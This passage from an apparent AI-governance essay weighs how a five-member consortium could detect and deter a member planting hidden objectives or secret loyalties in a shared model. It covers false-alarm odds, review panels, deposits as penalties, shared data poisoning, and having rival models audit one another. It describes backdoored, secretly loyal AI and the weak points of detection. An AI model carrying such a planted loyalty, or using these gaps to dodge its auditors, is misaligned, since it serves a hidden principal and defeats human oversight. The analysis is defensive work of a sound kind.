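More testing also means more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has planted an objective, and that F's test detects planted objectives 35.5 per cent of the time and wrongly raises the alarm on 5 per cent of clean models. The chance that an alarm is correct is

0.05 × 0.355 / (0.05 × 0.355 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent

Nearly three in four alarms would be false. If F repeated the test with fresh questions and got a second alarm, the chance that the weakness was real would rise to about 73 per cent, provided the two results were independent. Even a real weakness might have arisen by accident.

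A defector could exploit this by accusing an honest rival or by stopping training on a pretext. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of such sabotage in exchange for quick emergency stops, and relies on senior approval to keep the stops short. For slower disputes, she points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where technical objections go to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command. Employees can appeal, and those who want to remain anonymous can have a representative speak for them.

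The five members could adopt a similar procedure. An alarm would pause the release, and a panel with no staff from the accuser or the accused would repeat the tests and examine the provenance record. A member would face penalties only if the panel found evidence that it had made the change deliberately. Some guilty members would go unpunished for lack of proof, but without this rule a member could easily remove a competitor by accusing it.

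### A dominant member

One member may have so much money or computing power that the others cannot enforce the rules against it. MacAskill gives the US 52 per cent of the votes because he doubts that it would join without a majority. The draft treaty treats enforcement as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, so the US could block any penalty against itself.

A dominant government may also control the evaluators. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* observes that US government agencies have good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign power, but not for models that secretly favour the executive branch, to which the agencies belong.

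The members can give a large contributor more of the profits and more votes on ordinary business, while giving each member one vote on releases, changes to the specification and the choice of evaluator. They can also bar an accused member from voting on its own case. Intelsat is a mildly encouraging precedent. The US had promised to renegotiate the initial terms in return for a quick and favourable start, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

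Physical control is harder to share. Bostrom would place many of the data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the US broke its promises. In the five-member design, D hosts everything, so the others need recent copies of the encrypted weights and an agreement with a second host. Otherwise, even if they caught D defecting, they could not expel it without losing access to the model.

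### Penalties and deterrence

A safeguard that often misses defection can still discourage it. Suppose a member would gain G if its defection stayed hidden and lose L if the others proved it, and that the chance of proof is p. The member can expect to lose by defecting if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If p, the chance of proof, is 0.2, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. That chance depends on both discovery and attribution. If the members would discover half of all planted objectives but could trace only two in five of those to whoever planted them, p would be 0.2. If a good provenance record let them trace nine in ten, p would rise to 0.45 without any improvement in the tests, and a loss of about 1.2 times the gain would be enough.

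Someone can also find the planted objective late. If the chance of finding it is 10 per cent each year, the chance that someone will have found it within five years is 41 per cent. The members should therefore keep their records, and their right to claim damages, for much longer than the model is in use.

What a defector stands to lose depends on who it is. Banerjee and Aarne expect a state to face diplomatic costs, sanctions or retaliation. These may not deter it if the model gives it a large military advantage, or if its partners depend on it for other things. MacAskill would exclude countries that break the rules from all AI-related trade. The leaders surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's top need, which suggests they do not think existing deterrence is adequate.

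Companies are probably easier to deter, because a contract can set the penalty in advance. Each could leave a deposit with a neutral bank and lose it, along with access to future models, if the panel found against it. With p at 0.2, deterring a company that could earn €50 million from hidden favouritism would require putting more than €200 million at risk. The contract should also make each company answerable for its employees, so that it can't blame an engineer and keep the benefit.

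Employees who corrupt a model may go to prison, but the law is not entirely clear. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether it covers staff who use legitimate access to corrupt a model. A consortium could partly address this by defining unauthorised changes in its employment contracts.

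Penalties may have no effect on an AI agent. Its developers can retrain it or shut it down, but nobody should rely on the threat of this to deter it, so the members have to limit what the agent can access.

Another drawback of expulsion is that it leaves the member's past contributions in the model, so the others may have to retrain from a checkpoint that predates them. The consortium would therefore benefit from saving a checkpoint before each member's data or reward first enters training.

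### Several models that check one another

Organisations could also each build their own models and use them to check one another. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that secret loyalties at different companies are uncorrelated, so a model from one company can help verify a model from another. Banerjee and Aarne likewise suggest that governments buy from several developers and have employees use one model to check another's work.

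The benefit could be large. If each of three models independently had a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance that all three were compromised and a 2.8 per cent chance that at least two were. Even two compromised models might serve different principals with no reason to protect each other's models.

*AI-Enabled Coups* takes this as a reason to avoid a single project unless other risks make one necessary. If one project is far ahead, its own staff will understand the latest methods of planting and detecting loyalties better than anyone outside it. Any AI system advanced enough to audit the model may come from the same project and share the model's loyalty. Several projects of similar ability could monitor one another.

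But the models may not be independent. Their developers collect much of the same public text, so the same poisoned documents could reach all of them. They may also use the same coding tools or train on one another's outputs. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research, and one state could have insiders at more than one company. If a single cause compromised all three models, the chance of having no honest checker would be 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

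Separate projects also lose the benefits that led the partners to cooperate. Each of three projects would have only a third of the computers if they were split evenly, and competition could encourage all three to cut corners. Members who have the resources for only one frontier model could compromise by building it together and having several smaller models review its work, each from a different member or an outside supplier. The smaller models would miss some things that only an equally capable model could notice. But D could not corrupt all of them by itself, and each member would have trained at least one of them.
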